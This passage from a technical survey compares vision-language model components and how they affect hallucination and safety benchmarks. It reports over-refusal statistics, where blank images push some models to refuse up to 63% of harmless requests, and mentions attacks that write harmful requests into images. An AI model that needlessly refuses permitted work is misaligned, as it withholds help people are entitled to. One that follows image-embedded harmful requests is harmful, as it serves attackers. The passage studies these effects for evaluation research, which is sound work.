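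A leaky benchmark can make the language backbone look decisive, because the backbone can refuse without the encoder. In the VLSBench example, refusing depends on recognising the syringes, so a weak encoder could make the model look less safe. A weak encoder could also make the model look safer on requests like the earlier one about "the item shown". Averaging the two kinds of request could hide the encoder's effect, so they need separate scores.

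Even a blank image can change how often a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models the same written requests with no image and with a blank white one. The image file was the same for every request, so it carried no information about any particular request. The harmless requests were chosen to sound toxic. Each percentage comes from 100 requests, so chance could move it by several points.

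| Model | Harmless requests refused: no image → blank image | Attack success rate: no image → blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

Judged only by attack success, the blank image made Claude safer. But it prevented 18 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and caused 51 extra refusals per 100 harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues give the condition under which such a trade breaks even. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, one harmful answer must be at least

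k = ((1 − π) / π) × (increase in over-refusal / decrease in attack success)

times as bad as one needless refusal. With π = 1%, this is 99 × 51/18, or about 280. Harmless requests in real use are mostly less sensitive than these, and Claude's refusals of entirely neutral instructions did not increase at all, so the actual figure would probably be lower.

The open models did not all change in the same direction. Over-refusal rose by about 30 points in Qwen3-VL-8B but did not change significantly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B or Pixtral-12B. The blank image raised the attack success rate from 48% to 81% in Pixtral-12B and by 39 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the basis of many component experiments.

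Qwen3-VL-8B also refused more harmless requests when the blank image was larger. It refused 54% without an image, 73% with a blank image of 64 visual tokens and 86% with one of 2,304. Adding filler text of about the same length did not raise refusals above 54%. Encoders often differ in how many visual tokens they produce, so swapping one encoder for another could change a safety score even if both record the same information.

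### Control conditions for every model

Three control conditions, run alongside the normal test, help to show where a difference comes from.

| Condition | Parts that process the input | Use |
|---|---|---|
| No image | language backbone only | shows what the model does from the text alone |
| Blank image | encoder, projector and language backbone | shows the effect of having visual tokens that carry no relevant information |
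| Caption in place of the image | language backbone only | shows what the backbone does when it receives the relevant facts as text |

With no image, neither the encoder nor the projector runs. If two models retrained with different encoders still get different scores, their backbones must have changed in different ways during training. If the backbone stayed frozen, the scores should be identical, so a difference would suggest an error in the test code. The no-image test suits requests that make sense as text, because a low attack success rate on "how do I make the item shown?" isn't evidence of safety when no item is shown.

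The blank image should be the same file for every request. Changing it from white to black raised over-refusal by 22 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so at least two colours are worth testing. The wording should also stay the same in every condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 14% of harmless requests with no system message. The rate rose to 24% when the system message was an instruction to respond to the text, and to 40% when the message also mentioned an attached file, although there was none.

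For the third condition, every model should receive the same caption, written by people or assembled from the image's labels. Ordinary captions omit objects, so a complete list of the labelled objects works better for POPE. If a model is given that list and still describes a cap that is not on it, the encoder and projector cannot be the cause. If the error disappears, any of the three parts could still be responsible, since the backbone may use visual tokens less well than words. In safety tests, adding the caption deliberately creates the leakage that VLSBench removes. A model that refuses when given the caption but complies when given the image has learned to refuse such requests but does not apply this to images.

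Here is an invented example with two VLMs that differ only in their encoder and the retraining that followed:

| Condition | Attack success rate, encoder A | Attack success rate, encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 30% | 22% |
| Blank image | 26% | 18% |
| No image | 12% | 12% |
| Caption | 10% | 10% |

The gap in the first row more likely arises because the models respond differently to visual tokens, whatever the image shows. It is just as large with blank images, so encoder B is unlikely to be helping the model recognise dangerous content, and the two backbones behave alike when they receive only text. The cause may be that the encoders produce different numbers of visual tokens, which a test with equal token counts could check.

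## Swapping the encoder or the language model and retraining

In a retrained swap, researchers train at least two complete models that differ in one pretrained part. Three research groups have done this for both the encoder and the language model in LLaVA-style models and tested the trained models on POPE. Their models have roughly 2 to 13 billion parameters.

### The procedure

1. Train a reference model from a published recipe and check that its scores match those of the released model.
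2. Replace the encoder or the language backbone, and start with a new projector in either case.
3. Train the projector and the backbone on the same data, in the same order, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes.
4. Test both models with the same questions, the same wording and the same method of choosing output tokens.

Karamcheti and colleagues used this method in 2024, with LLaVA-1.5, which combines CLIP at 336 pixels with the Vicuna v1.5 language model, as the reference. Their 7B reproduction had the same POPE accuracy as the released model, 86.57%, and came within 0.3 points of it on VQAv2. But it scored 3.0 points lower on VizWiz, a set of questions that includes unanswerable ones, and 5.4 points higher on RefCOCO, which tests whether a model can locate a described object. A three-point change on VizWiz after a swap is therefore no larger than the change they got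 from retraining the same design.

They made one change at a time from this reference. They fixed the random starting weights and the order of the training batches, and always took the most probable next token when generating answers. This makes comparisons repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the scores would vary with other seeds. Their experiments with longer training give a rough idea. POPE accuracy was 86.57, 86.80, 87.78, 87.03 and 86.86 after 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 passes through the data, respectively. The scores follow no steady trend, so I would be cautious about any POPE difference of less than about a point from a single run.

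Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 86.57 on POPE in Karamcheti et al. and 85.6 in Cocchi et al. Different metrics may explain part of the gap, since the 86.57 is accuracy and many other papers report F1.

To combine twelve tests with different scales, Karamcheti and colleagues converted each score to a z-score:

z = (model's score − mean score of all models on that test) / standard deviation of those scores

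They then paired models with and without a given change, took the differences in z-scores and ran a one-sided t-test with a threshold of p < 0.01. A small p-value means that one choice did better fairly consistently across the tests. It doesn't show how large the effect on hallucination was, and only one of the twelve tests was built to measure hallucination.

### Encoder swaps on POPE

The encoder comparison produced a very small p-value, 7.11 × 10⁻⁸, in favour of CLIP and SigLIP over DINOv2 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify the images in ImageNet. All four models used 224-pixel images. These are three of the twelve scores:

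| Encoder | POPE | TextVQA | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ViT | 82.08 | 12.31 | 43.24 |
| DINOv2 | 84.84 | 12.62 | 28.65 |
| CLIP | 85.80 | 36.61 | 59.88 |
| SigLIP | 85.07 | 40.50 | 57.94 |

SigLIP beats DINOv2 by 28 points at reading text in images, but by only 0.2 points on POPE, a hallucination test. The p-value is therefore good evidence that encoders trained with captions make better general-purpose VLMs, but weak evidence that they reduce hallucination. On VSR, a true/false test of spatial relations, all four models scored 51.47. A model would get about the same score by always giving the more common answer, so the VSR results can't be used to compare the encoders.

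Karamcheti and colleagues point out that the gap may come from the training data rather than the training objective. CLIP and SigLIP learned from internet images, including sketches, diagrams and animated graphics, which are missing from ImageNet and from DINOv2's training data. Liu and colleagues' results with matched encoders fit this explanation on general questions, where the gap nearly disappeared, but not on reading text, where CLIP kept a clear lead.

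They also combined encoders by joining their feature vectors patch by patch, which leaves the number of visual tokens unchanged. Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP raised POPE accuracy from 86.52 to 88.30, so DINOv2 seems to supply information that SigLIP lacks, although DINOv2 alone scores lower. Adding DINOv2 to CLIP raised POPE accuracy by only 0.3 points, and the TextVQA score fell from 49.66 to 15.67.

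Cocchi and colleagues (2025) paired each of five vision encoders with each of two language models. They trained every pair with LLaVA-1.5's two stages and hyperparameters, keeping the encoder frozen. Besides the three encoders described earlier, they tested SigLIP 2 and a version of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any image patch.

| Encoder | POPE with Phi-4-3.8B | POPE with Gemma-2-9B |
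|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| DINOv2 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 85.2 | 84.0 |
| SigLIP | 86.4 | 86.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 86.5 | 86.1 |

Both versions of DINOv2 come last with either backbone, though they also had the lowest image resolution. The best encoder is SigLIP 2 with the smaller backbone and CLIP with the larger one. Cocchi and colleagues conclude that the SigLIP encoders consistently outperform the others, which is true of most of their tests but not of POPE with the larger backbone. Even there, CLIP's lead may depend on the training captions. When they replaced the captions in the first training stage with the same number from another collection, LAION, the model with SigLIP 2 and Gemma-2-9B rose from 86.1 to 86.9. They did not retrain the CLIP model on those captions, so it is unclear which encoder would have scored higher.

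Encoders with more unusual training differ much more. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six encoders, each paired with Llama 3.2 3B. All six used 336-pixel images and 576 visual tokens, whereas both numbers varied between encoders in the comparison by Cocchi and colleagues. But the second training stage also updated the encoder, so the results reflect both the choice of encoder and how well it adapted.

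| Encoder | Known for | POPE F1 | Absent objects reported as present | AutoHallusion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | matching images with text | 86.8 | 5.7% | 44.3% |
| DINOv2 | fine visual detail | 87.0 | 7.3% | 41.5% |
| ConvNeXt | general-purpose features | 85.9 | 8.7% | 48.0% |
| EVA-02 | general-purpose features | 86.8 | 12.1% | 47.6% |
| SAM | outlining objects | 81.5 | 24.4% | 45.9% |
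| Vary | reading text | 77.1 | 39.1% | 46.0% |

The fourth column follows from the published precision and recall, assuming that half the questions concern objects that are present:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 / precision − 1)

Here, only reports of absent objects count as hallucinations. The model with EVA-02 made about twice as many of these errors as the model with CLIP, but it missed fewer of the objects that were there, so the two had the same F1. CLIP is therefore the better of the two for someone who wants fewer hallucinated objects.

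The encoders rank in yet another order on AutoHallusion, which uses images altered to conflict with what a model would expect. DINOv2, which has the best F1 on POPE, has the worst score on AutoHallusion.

I found less evidence from newer backbones, and the clearest example doesn't measure hallucination. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares Qwen's own encoder with SigLIP 2, each joined to the same 1.7B Qwen3 language model and trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Qwen's encoder did better on all five tests, with leads ranging from 1.5 points on reading text to 7.4 points on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. The two encoders had scored within half a point of each other on ImageNet classification. So an encoder's advantage can persist through far more training than LLaVA-1.5 received, and its classification score may not predict that advantage.

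### How encoders differ by type of hallucination

Wang and colleagues built VHBench-10 to cover errors other than invented objects. It has about 10,000 examples spanning ten types of error. They took 2,000 images with detailed captions and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the captions, introducing one error in each rewrite, such as a wrong colour or a wrong number of cats. They skipped error types that didn't apply to an image, such as text errors for an image that contained no text.

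The model does not write anything in this test. It receives the image with the true caption R and then with the false caption H, and the researchers compute the perplexity of each. For a caption of T tokens w₁ to w_T, perplexity has the standard form

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | image, prompt, earlier tokens))

A lower value means that the model finds the caption more probable. The model makes an error if PPL(R) > PPL(H). These are the error rates, in percent, for seven of the ten types:

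| Type of error | CLIP | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | EVA-02 | SAM | Vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that is absent | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Colour | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| Counting | 7.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Text in the image | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.3 | 10.2 | 16.2 | 8.4 |
| Position in the image | 11.0 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| Partly hidden objects | 5.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
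| Interaction between people or objects | 6.8 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

Of the six encoders, CLIP has the lowest error rate for absent objects, the type of error that POPE measures, but the highest for six of the other nine types. Its average error rate over all ten types, weighted equally, is also the highest, at 6.6%, compared with 4.2% for ConvNeXt. A developer who chose an encoder by its POPE score could therefore get more errors of other types.

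Some of the explanations are less certain than the differences they explain. Wang and colleagues attribute Vary's low error rate on text to its training in text recognition, but ConvNeXt, which had no such specialised training, has the same rate. With about 1,000 examples per type on average, a gap of 0.2 points is about two captions. Choosing between two finished captions is also easier than writing one, because an oddity in the false caption may give it away without the image. Running the test without images would show how often this happens.

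### Language-model swaps

Cocchi and colleagues also kept CLIP fixed and trained VLMs with five language models. MMMU consists of college-level questions in many subjects.

| Language backbone | POPE | MMMU | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.0 | 33.4 | 54.4 |
| Phi-4-3.8B | 85.9 | 38.8 | 54.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 85.1 | 39.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 85.1 | 38.1 | 56.3 |
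| Gemma-2-9B | 86.8 | 37.9 | 60.7 |

POPE scores span 1.7 points and MMMU scores span 6.0. Gemma-2-2B beats LLaMA-3.1-8B on POPE with about a quarter of the parameters, but has the lowest MMMU score. Knowledge and reasoning evidently matter for MMMU but do little to help a model judge whether an object, such as a chair, is in the picture.

The number of test questions limits how finely these scores can rank models. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, the standard error of a score is about

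SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 0.4 points on POPE, which has 8,910 questions in this study, and 1.6 points on MMMU, which has 900. The gap between 33.4 and 39.4 on MMMU is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but the other four backbones are too close together to rank. These standard errors leave out variation between training runs, so a second run could plausibly reverse Gemma-2-2B's 0.9-point lead over LLaMA-3.1-8B on POPE. It would be much more surprising if the larger model turned out to have a big advantage.

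Cocchi and colleagues say that their models are less prone to object hallucination than earlier LLaVA models. The POPE scores support this for three of the five. The other two both scored 85.1, below the 85.6 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. One uses LLaMA-3.1 as its language model, and the other uses a version of LLaMA-3.1 that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 reasoning model. This extra training left the POPE score unchanged but lowered the score on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, from 72.4 to 61.3.

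Karamcheti and colleagues found an even narrower range on POPE. Their 7B models scored 86.57 with Vicuna, 86.74 with Llama-2, 87.10 with base Mistral and 87.50 with Mistral Instruct. Across all twelve tests, the conversation-tuned Vicuna was not significantly better than the base model Llama-2 (p = 0.35). Removing the 40,000 text-only conversations from the training data changed Vicuna's POPE score by 0.7 points, more than replacing Vicuna with base Mistral did.

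POPE does not capture the extra hallucination that Karamcheti and colleagues observed in the Vicuna models' longer answers. In one example, the Vicuna model stated that a man was also holding a knife when he was not. POPE would detect this error only if one of its questions about that picture mentioned a knife. The researchers showed examples but did not measure how often the errors occurred. A caption test with the same template and matched answer lengths would settle whether Vicuna's tuning is responsible.

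Models with nearly equal accuracy can also differ greatly in which questions they get right. If two models both score 86%, one could be right and the other wrong on anywhere from none to 28% of the questions. *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs* (Horawalavithana, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested for such differences in VLMs built on LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3.1 with the same CLIP encoder and training data, though it didn't include a hallucination benchmark. On VQA-Scene, a set of 1,000 questions about everyday scenes, accuracy rose from 61.8% with LLaMA-1 to 65.6% with LLaMA-3.1. The LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 models succeeded on almost the same questions (r = 0.91), but the LLaMA-3.1 model tended to succeed where the LLaMA-1 model failed (r = −0.27).

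A negative correlation is odd, because some questions are harder than others for any model. The newest model may use visual information differently, as Horawalavithana and colleagues suggest, but a change in how it formats its answers could also produce the correlation. Format can matter a lot, as in another of their tests, which asked for the latitude and longitude of a place in a geological image. The two older models named cities and states instead and scored zero, while the newest scored 76.5%. All three did about equally well at describing the same kind of image in words. Publishing the answers to each question, along with the totals, would let readers tell a change in how the model uses visual information from a change in how it formats its answers.

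### Does one part dominate?

Comparing how much scores change when each part is swapped can test claims that the encoder or the language model is "the" source of hallucination. The table gives the difference, in points, between the highest and lowest scores in each set of swaps.

| Test and study | Language models swapped | Encoders swapped |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, Karamcheti and colleagues (7B) | 0.9 | 3.7 |
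| POPE, Cocchi and colleagues | 1.7 | 1.3 with Phi-4; 2.8 with Gemma-2 |
| TextVQA, Cocchi and colleagues | 6.7 | 18.4 with Phi-4; 18.8 with Gemma-2 |
| MMMU, Cocchi and colleagues | 6.0 | 2.1 with Phi-4; 1.8 with Gemma-2 |
| POPE F1, Wang and colleagues | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| AutoHallusion, Wang and colleagues | 8.9 | 6.5 |

The encoder matters more for reading text, and the language model matters more for college-level questions. Which matters more for hallucination depends on the test and, to a large degree, on which encoders and language models the researchers compared. The 9.9-point range across encoders in the fifth row is due to SAM and Vary, which few developers would use as the only encoder of a general VLM. Without them, the range is 1.1 points, less than the range across language models. Leaving out the ImageNet classifier reduces the 3.7-point range in the first row to 1.0. With commonly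 used encoders, neither part has a clearly larger effect on POPE scores.

False-alarm rates are somewhat better evidence of the encoder's influence. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, they stayed between 5% and 6% for all three language models with CLIP, but ranged from 5.7% to 12.1% across CLIP, DINOv2, ConvNeXt and EVA-02. The result for one of the language models, Qwen2.5-3B, is doubtful because the paper gives it identical POPE accuracy, precision, recall and F1 with CLIP alone and with six encoders combined. This may be a copying error.

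The strongest evidence that the choice of language model matters comes from AutoHallusion, and it depends on the same Qwen model. With CLIP as the encoder, Qwen2.5-3B scored 53.2%, while Vicuna-7B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 44.5% and 44.3%, so without Qwen the choice of language model would appear to make almost no difference.

None of the three groups measured an attack success rate. Karamcheti and colleagues tried some offensive prompts, but only as a rough check. The three groups' swaps therefore can't show that either the encoder or the language model is the main influence on safety.

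### What a single change cannot show

Each swap measures an effect at one reference model. Suppose researchers have a reference with encoder V₁ and language model L₁, then change only the encoder to V₂, and separately only the language model to L₂. If the effects simply add up, the model with both changes should score

S(V₂, L₂) = S(V₂, L₁) + S(V₁, L₂) − S(V₁, L₁)

Testing whether the two effects add up requires a fourth model with both changes, which Cocchi and colleagues trained for some pairs. CLIP with Phi-4 scores 85.9 on POPE. Changing the encoder to SigLIP raises this to 86.4, and changing the language model to Gemma-2-9B instead raises it to 86.8. If the effects added up, both changes together would give 86.4 + 86.8 − 85.9 = 87.3. The actual score was 86.1. The 1.2-point shortfall is not far above the likely noise, but a developer who picked the better option in each separate comparison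 would have ended up with a lower score than from either change alone.

Encoder rankings can also change with the size of the model the encoders are attached to. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) found this after swapping encoders in robot-control models of 450 million and 3.3 billion parameters and training only a thin projector. *LeVLJEPA* found that three encoders ranked in the same order with two frozen language models, but those models had 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence that rankings hold across larger differences in scale.

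The training data used to connect the encoder to the language model may also matter. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that vision and language models organise concepts differently because images and text contain different information. For one pair of photographs, the similarity between the images was 0.96 in an image model, while the similarity between their captions was only 0.44 in a text model. They found that VLMs failed less often when the representations of their two parts were better matched, though this is a correlation and better-matched encoders may have other advantages. They also showed that a VLM can fail to recognise a concept that both its encoder and its language model represent, if the concept is missing from the paired training data. An encoder could therefore look poor in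 a swap experiment because the shared data never linked the visual information it captures to words.

The earlier caution about shared settings also applies here, because Cocchi and colleagues took their hyperparameters from a recipe designed around CLIP and Vicuna. The three groups also tested their models straight after visual instruction tuning, so their results don't show whether differences between encoders or language models would remain after alignment training.

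## Separating image resolution from encoder choice and token count

When Cocchi and colleagues swapped encoders, they also changed the image size, which may explain part of SigLIP's lead. Changing the image size alone is hard because in most VLMs a larger image also produces more visual tokens and often requires a different version of the encoder.

### How image size sets the number of tokens

For a square image R pixels wide and patches P pixels wide, the encoder produces

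N = ⌊R / P⌋²

visual tokens, provided that nothing merges them afterwards. The brackets mean rounding down. With 14-pixel patches, this gives:

| Image width in pixels | Patches per side | Visual tokens | Multiple of the 224-pixel count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 16 | 256 | 1 |
| 336 | 24 | 576 | 2.25 |
| 384 | 27 | 729 | 2.85 |
| 448 | 32 | 1,024 | 4 |
| 672 | 48 | 2,304 | 9 |

Attention computation rises even faster than token count, because attention compares every token with every other. Karamcheti and colleagues point out that doubling the image width gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as much attention computation.

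The encoder's weights usually change too. A standard vision transformer has a learned position vector for each patch, so a CLIP model trained on 224-pixel images has a grid of 16 by 16 positions and cannot directly take a grid of 24 by 24. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, released a separate 336-pixel version that it had trained further at the larger size. Replacing one version with the other changes the detail in the image, the number of tokens and the encoder's weights all at once. (A later section examines a published comparison of 224 and 336 pixels, in CoSimUE.)

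### Separating detail from token count

Four ways of preparing the same photographs can separate these effects. The hallucination rates here are invented.

| Condition | Preparation | Visual tokens | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | shrink to 224 pixels | 256 | 20% |
| B | shrink to 224 pixels, then enlarge to 448 | 1,024 | 19% |
| C | shrink to 448 pixels | 1,024 | 15% |
| D | as in C, then average each two-by-two block of feature vectors | 256 | 16% |

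An ordinary resolution test compares only A and C, and would find a drop of 5 points. Condition B splits the drop in two:

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B) = −1 + (−4)

Enlarging a small image adds tokens but no detail, and it accounts for only 1 of the 5 points here. The other 4 come from detail, since B and C have the same number of tokens. Condition D tests whether the detail still helps after the tokens are pooled back to 256. If D had scored 20%, like A, the extra detail would have helped only when the language backbone received more tokens. Averaging is the simplest way to pool tokens, and the next section covers projectors that compress them in other ways.

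The difference between A and B reflects more than token count. Enlarging the image also makes each object cover four times as many patches, and an encoder trained at 224 pixels may handle the larger grid badly. Comparing B with C avoids both problems because both conditions are equally affected. Researchers should also retrain the projector and backbone for each condition. Otherwise, a model trained on sharp images may do badly on blurred ones simply because they are unfamiliar.

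The remaining difficulty is getting one encoder to accept several image sizes. Researchers can interpolate its position vectors to fit a larger grid, but this usually requires further training on a large set of images and captions, according to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5. Some newer models already accept several sizes. Gemma 4, for example, lets the user choose the number of visual tokens, although raising that number normally adds detail as well.

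Cutting the image into tiles avoids retraining the encoder. A 448-pixel image becomes four 224-pixel tiles, which the original encoder processes one at a time. But the encoder can't combine information across tiles, so an object on a boundary is encoded in pieces. LLaVA-1.5-HD, a tiled version of LLaVA-1.5, therefore also includes a shrunken view of the whole image. In a 7B model, adding this view raised scores from 62.9 to 63.8 on GQA, a set of questions about scenes, and from 31.9 to 35.1 on MM-Vet. Tiling itself evidently lowers performance, so to isolate the effect of detail in a tiled model, the low-resolution condition should also enlarge the small image and cut it into tiles.

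### What the tests on hallucination separate

In early 2024, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* recommended higher resolution to reduce hallucination. Some of the early evidence came from *HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which scored detailed descriptions of 100 images by using GPT-4 to match the objects mentioned with human annotations. The table lists its tests alongside those of three other groups. All the models follow the LLaVA design, with backbones of 3.8 to 13 billion parameters. Only the last test dates from 2025.

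| Test | Same encoder weights? | Same number of tokens? | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Li and colleagues: 336 pixels → tiles | no | no | POPE F1 up 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Karamcheti and colleagues: CLIP, 224 → 336 pixels | no | no | POPE accuracy up 0.8 |
| Karamcheti and colleagues: SigLIP, 224 → 384 pixels | no | no | POPE accuracy up 1.7 |
| Zhai and colleagues: 224 → 336 pixels | no | no | CHAIR_I from 19.3% to 16.0% |
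| Zhai and colleagues: 224 pixels → nine tiles | yes | no | CHAIR_I from 21.7% or 25.3% to 18.7% |
| Zhai and colleagues: 112 pixels enlarged to 224 → true 224 | yes | yes | CHAIR_I from 21.7% to 19.3% |
| Cocchi and colleagues: one scale → three scales | yes | yes | POPE between 0.7 down and 1.0 up |

Only the last two tests separate detail from token count.

Liu, Li and colleagues state that moving to inputs of about 448 pixels significantly reduced hallucination in detailed descriptions, but they give no score. Their POPE results are for 13B models, and the gains are small. Besides taking larger inputs, the tiled model uses the 224-pixel version of CLIP instead of the ordinary model's 336-pixel version, and it produces up to 6 × 256 + 256 = 1,792 tokens for an image in six tiles, compared with 576. In a separate comparison of 224 and 336 pixels in a 7B model, they report GQA, MME and MM-Vet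 but not POPE.

Karamcheti and colleagues found that higher resolution significantly improved results across their twelve tests (p = 6.05 × 10⁻⁴). As with their encoder comparison, most of the evidence comes from tests of abilities other than avoiding hallucination. TextVQA scores rose by 7.8 points with CLIP and 12.2 with SigLIP, while scores on POPE, which tests for object hallucination, rose by 0.8 and 1.7.

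How images were made square had about as large an effect on POPE. At 336 pixels, a padded 640 × 480 photograph covers 24 × 18 = 432 of the 576 patches, while a stretched one fills all of them. Scaling the photograph to fill the square and cropping the excess keeps finer detail but cuts off a quarter of the width.

| Encoder and image width | Padding | Stretching | Cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 86.57 | 87.01 | 85.42 |
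| SigLIP, 384 pixels | 86.78 | 86.52 | 84.62 |

With cropping, the 384-pixel SigLIP model scored lower on POPE than the 224-pixel model, which scored 85.07. The crop probably removed some of the objects in POPE's questions. A resolution test that also changes the resizing method could therefore show the opposite of resolution's true effect.

### The two tests with a fixed token count

Zhai and colleagues shrank images to 112 pixels and enlarged them again to 224 before passing them to the encoder of a LLaVA model with Llama 2 13B. This removed detail but kept the encoder and the 256 tokens. CHAIR_I was 2.4 points higher than with true 224-pixel images, and the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object rose from 74% to 79%. Descriptions in both conditions were about equally long and mentioned about nine objects, so length doesn't explain the difference.

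This is the right kind of comparison, but it is small. The model hallucinated about 198 of 912 objects with blurred images and 177 of 918 with sharper ones. The number of descriptions with an error differed by five out of 100. If the two sets were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 6 points. It is probably somewhat lower because both conditions used the same images, but I would still treat the result as suggestive. The paper's account of the test also doesn't mention retraining the model on blurred images, so some of the extra errors may come from unfamiliar input.

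The same paper's tiling test appears to contain a copying error. All five figures for the 7B model at 224 pixels are identical to those for the 13B model with blurred images, and elsewhere the paper gives the 7B model a CHAIR_I of 25.3% instead of 21.7%. Tiling lowers CHAIR_I to 18.7%, an improvement on either figure, but it also raises the number of tokens from 256 to 2,304. At 336 pixels, the 7B model had almost the same CHAIR_I, 18.9%, with only 576 tokens. This is some evidence that adding tokens does little by itself, although the 336-pixel model used a different version of CLIP.

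That would fit with evidence cited in *SeeMe* (2026), which proposes editing visual tokens to reduce hallucination. The paper notes that large images can produce several thousand visual tokens, and cites studies suggesting that many of them receive little attention from the text and contribute little to the answer.

Cocchi and colleagues used a multi-scale method called S2. They enlarged each image to two and three times the encoder's normal width, then cut the enlarged copies into four and nine tiles respectively. The encoder processed these 13 tiles and the original, 14 images in total. They pooled the features from each scale back to the normal grid and joined the three vectors for each position end to end. The language backbone therefore received the same number of tokens as before, built from vectors three times as long.

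| Backbone and encoder | POPE: one scale → three | TextVQA: one scale → three |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-3.8B, CLIP | 85.9 → 86.9 | 54.0 → 54.9 |
| Phi-4-3.8B, SigLIP 2 | 86.5 → 87.4 | 59.7 → 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, CLIP | 86.8 → 86.1 | 60.7 → 63.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SigLIP 2 | 86.1 → 86.7 | 66.7 → 68.1 |

TextVQA improved in all four pairs, by 1.7 points on average. POPE improved in three of the four, and its average gain across all four was 0.45 points. If the method had no effect on POPE, at least three of the four pairs would still improve by chance about 31% of the time. No POPE change was larger than the roughly one point by which training runs could plausibly differ.

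POPE may also be poorly suited to detecting an effect. Its COCO photographs are at most 640 pixels wide or high, so a copy at 672 pixels, twice CLIP's normal width, already contains all their detail, and a copy at 1,008 pixels adds none. TextVQA's photographs are usually larger, which may partly explain why the gains on that benchmark are more consistent.

The longer vectors also give the projector's first layer three times as many weights, and the encoder needs 14 times as much computation. A control could make all three copies from an image already shrunk to the normal width, which would keep the tiling, vector length and projector the same but add no detail. Without this control, even the TextVQA gains can't be attributed entirely to resolution. Cocchi and colleagues conclude that both resolution and the number of visual tokens are critical, especially for small models. The multi-scale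 test can't support the claim about tokens because it holds their number constant.

### Blurred images during training

Resolution may matter more during training than during use. Liu, Li and colleagues propose the same explanation for this as Zhai and colleagues. If a training caption mentions a person behind a train window who is too small for the encoder to register, the language backbone can make the word "person" more probable only by relying on the rest of the scene and caption. After many such examples, it learns to name objects that are likely to be there, and does the same when describing new images.

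Zhai and colleagues tested part of this explanation. In the training captions, they put brackets around annotated objects that an automatic image tagger could not detect. After fine-tuning on these captions, LLaVA-7B bracketed some objects in its own descriptions. Of the bracketed objects, 63.9% were hallucinated, compared with 17.1% of the others, so the model can partly distinguish guessed objects from the rest. This supports a link between undetectable objects in the training data and hallucination, but the experiment did not vary resolution.

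A more direct test would be to train one model on blurred images and another on sharp ones, with the same captions, and then test both on both kinds of image. If the explanation is right, the model trained on blurred images should hallucinate more even when tested on sharp ones. Some of the extra hallucination could be due to unfamiliar input, so a third model should be trained on blurred images with the undetectable objects removed from the captions. If the third model hallucinated less than the first, the captions would be at least partly responsible. That result would also mean that increasing the resolution of a finished model could help less than retraining it at the higher resolution.

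### Safety scores

None of these four groups measured attack success rate at different resolutions. I found no controlled test of how resolution affects any safety score, though one may exist.

Detail and token count could affect safety in opposite directions. An attacker can write a harmful request in the image, and higher resolution makes that text easier for the model to read. This could raise the attack success rate even if the model is no less likely to refuse the requests it can read. More tokens might instead lead to more refusals. In the blank-image tests described earlier, Qwen3-VL-8B refused more harmless requests when the blank image was larger, but this result comes from one model and doesn't measure attack success.

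Researchers could separate the two effects by running conditions A to D on both harmful and harmless requests written in images. Comparing B with C would show whether legibility raises the attack success rate, and the harmless requests would show whether having more tokens makes the model refuse more requests of every kind.

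## Testing projector designs

The resolution test above used averaging to reduce 1,024 feature vectors to 256 visual tokens. Averaging is one of several ways to build a projector, and the designs differ in how many tokens they pass on and what they discard. Their effects are harder to test than an encoder's, because most projectors start untrained and have to be fitted to the encoder and language model they connect.

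### What each design passes on

Take a 336-pixel image that CLIP has turned into 576 feature vectors, f₁ to f₅₇₆, each with 1,024 numbers. The language backbone takes vectors of 4,096 numbers. The simplest projector, which the original LLaVA used in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), multiplies every feature vector by the same trained matrix:

xᵢ = W fᵢ

For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues replaced this linear map with a two-layer MLP, which has a second matrix and a nonlinear function φ between the two:

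xᵢ = W₂ φ(W₁ fᵢ)

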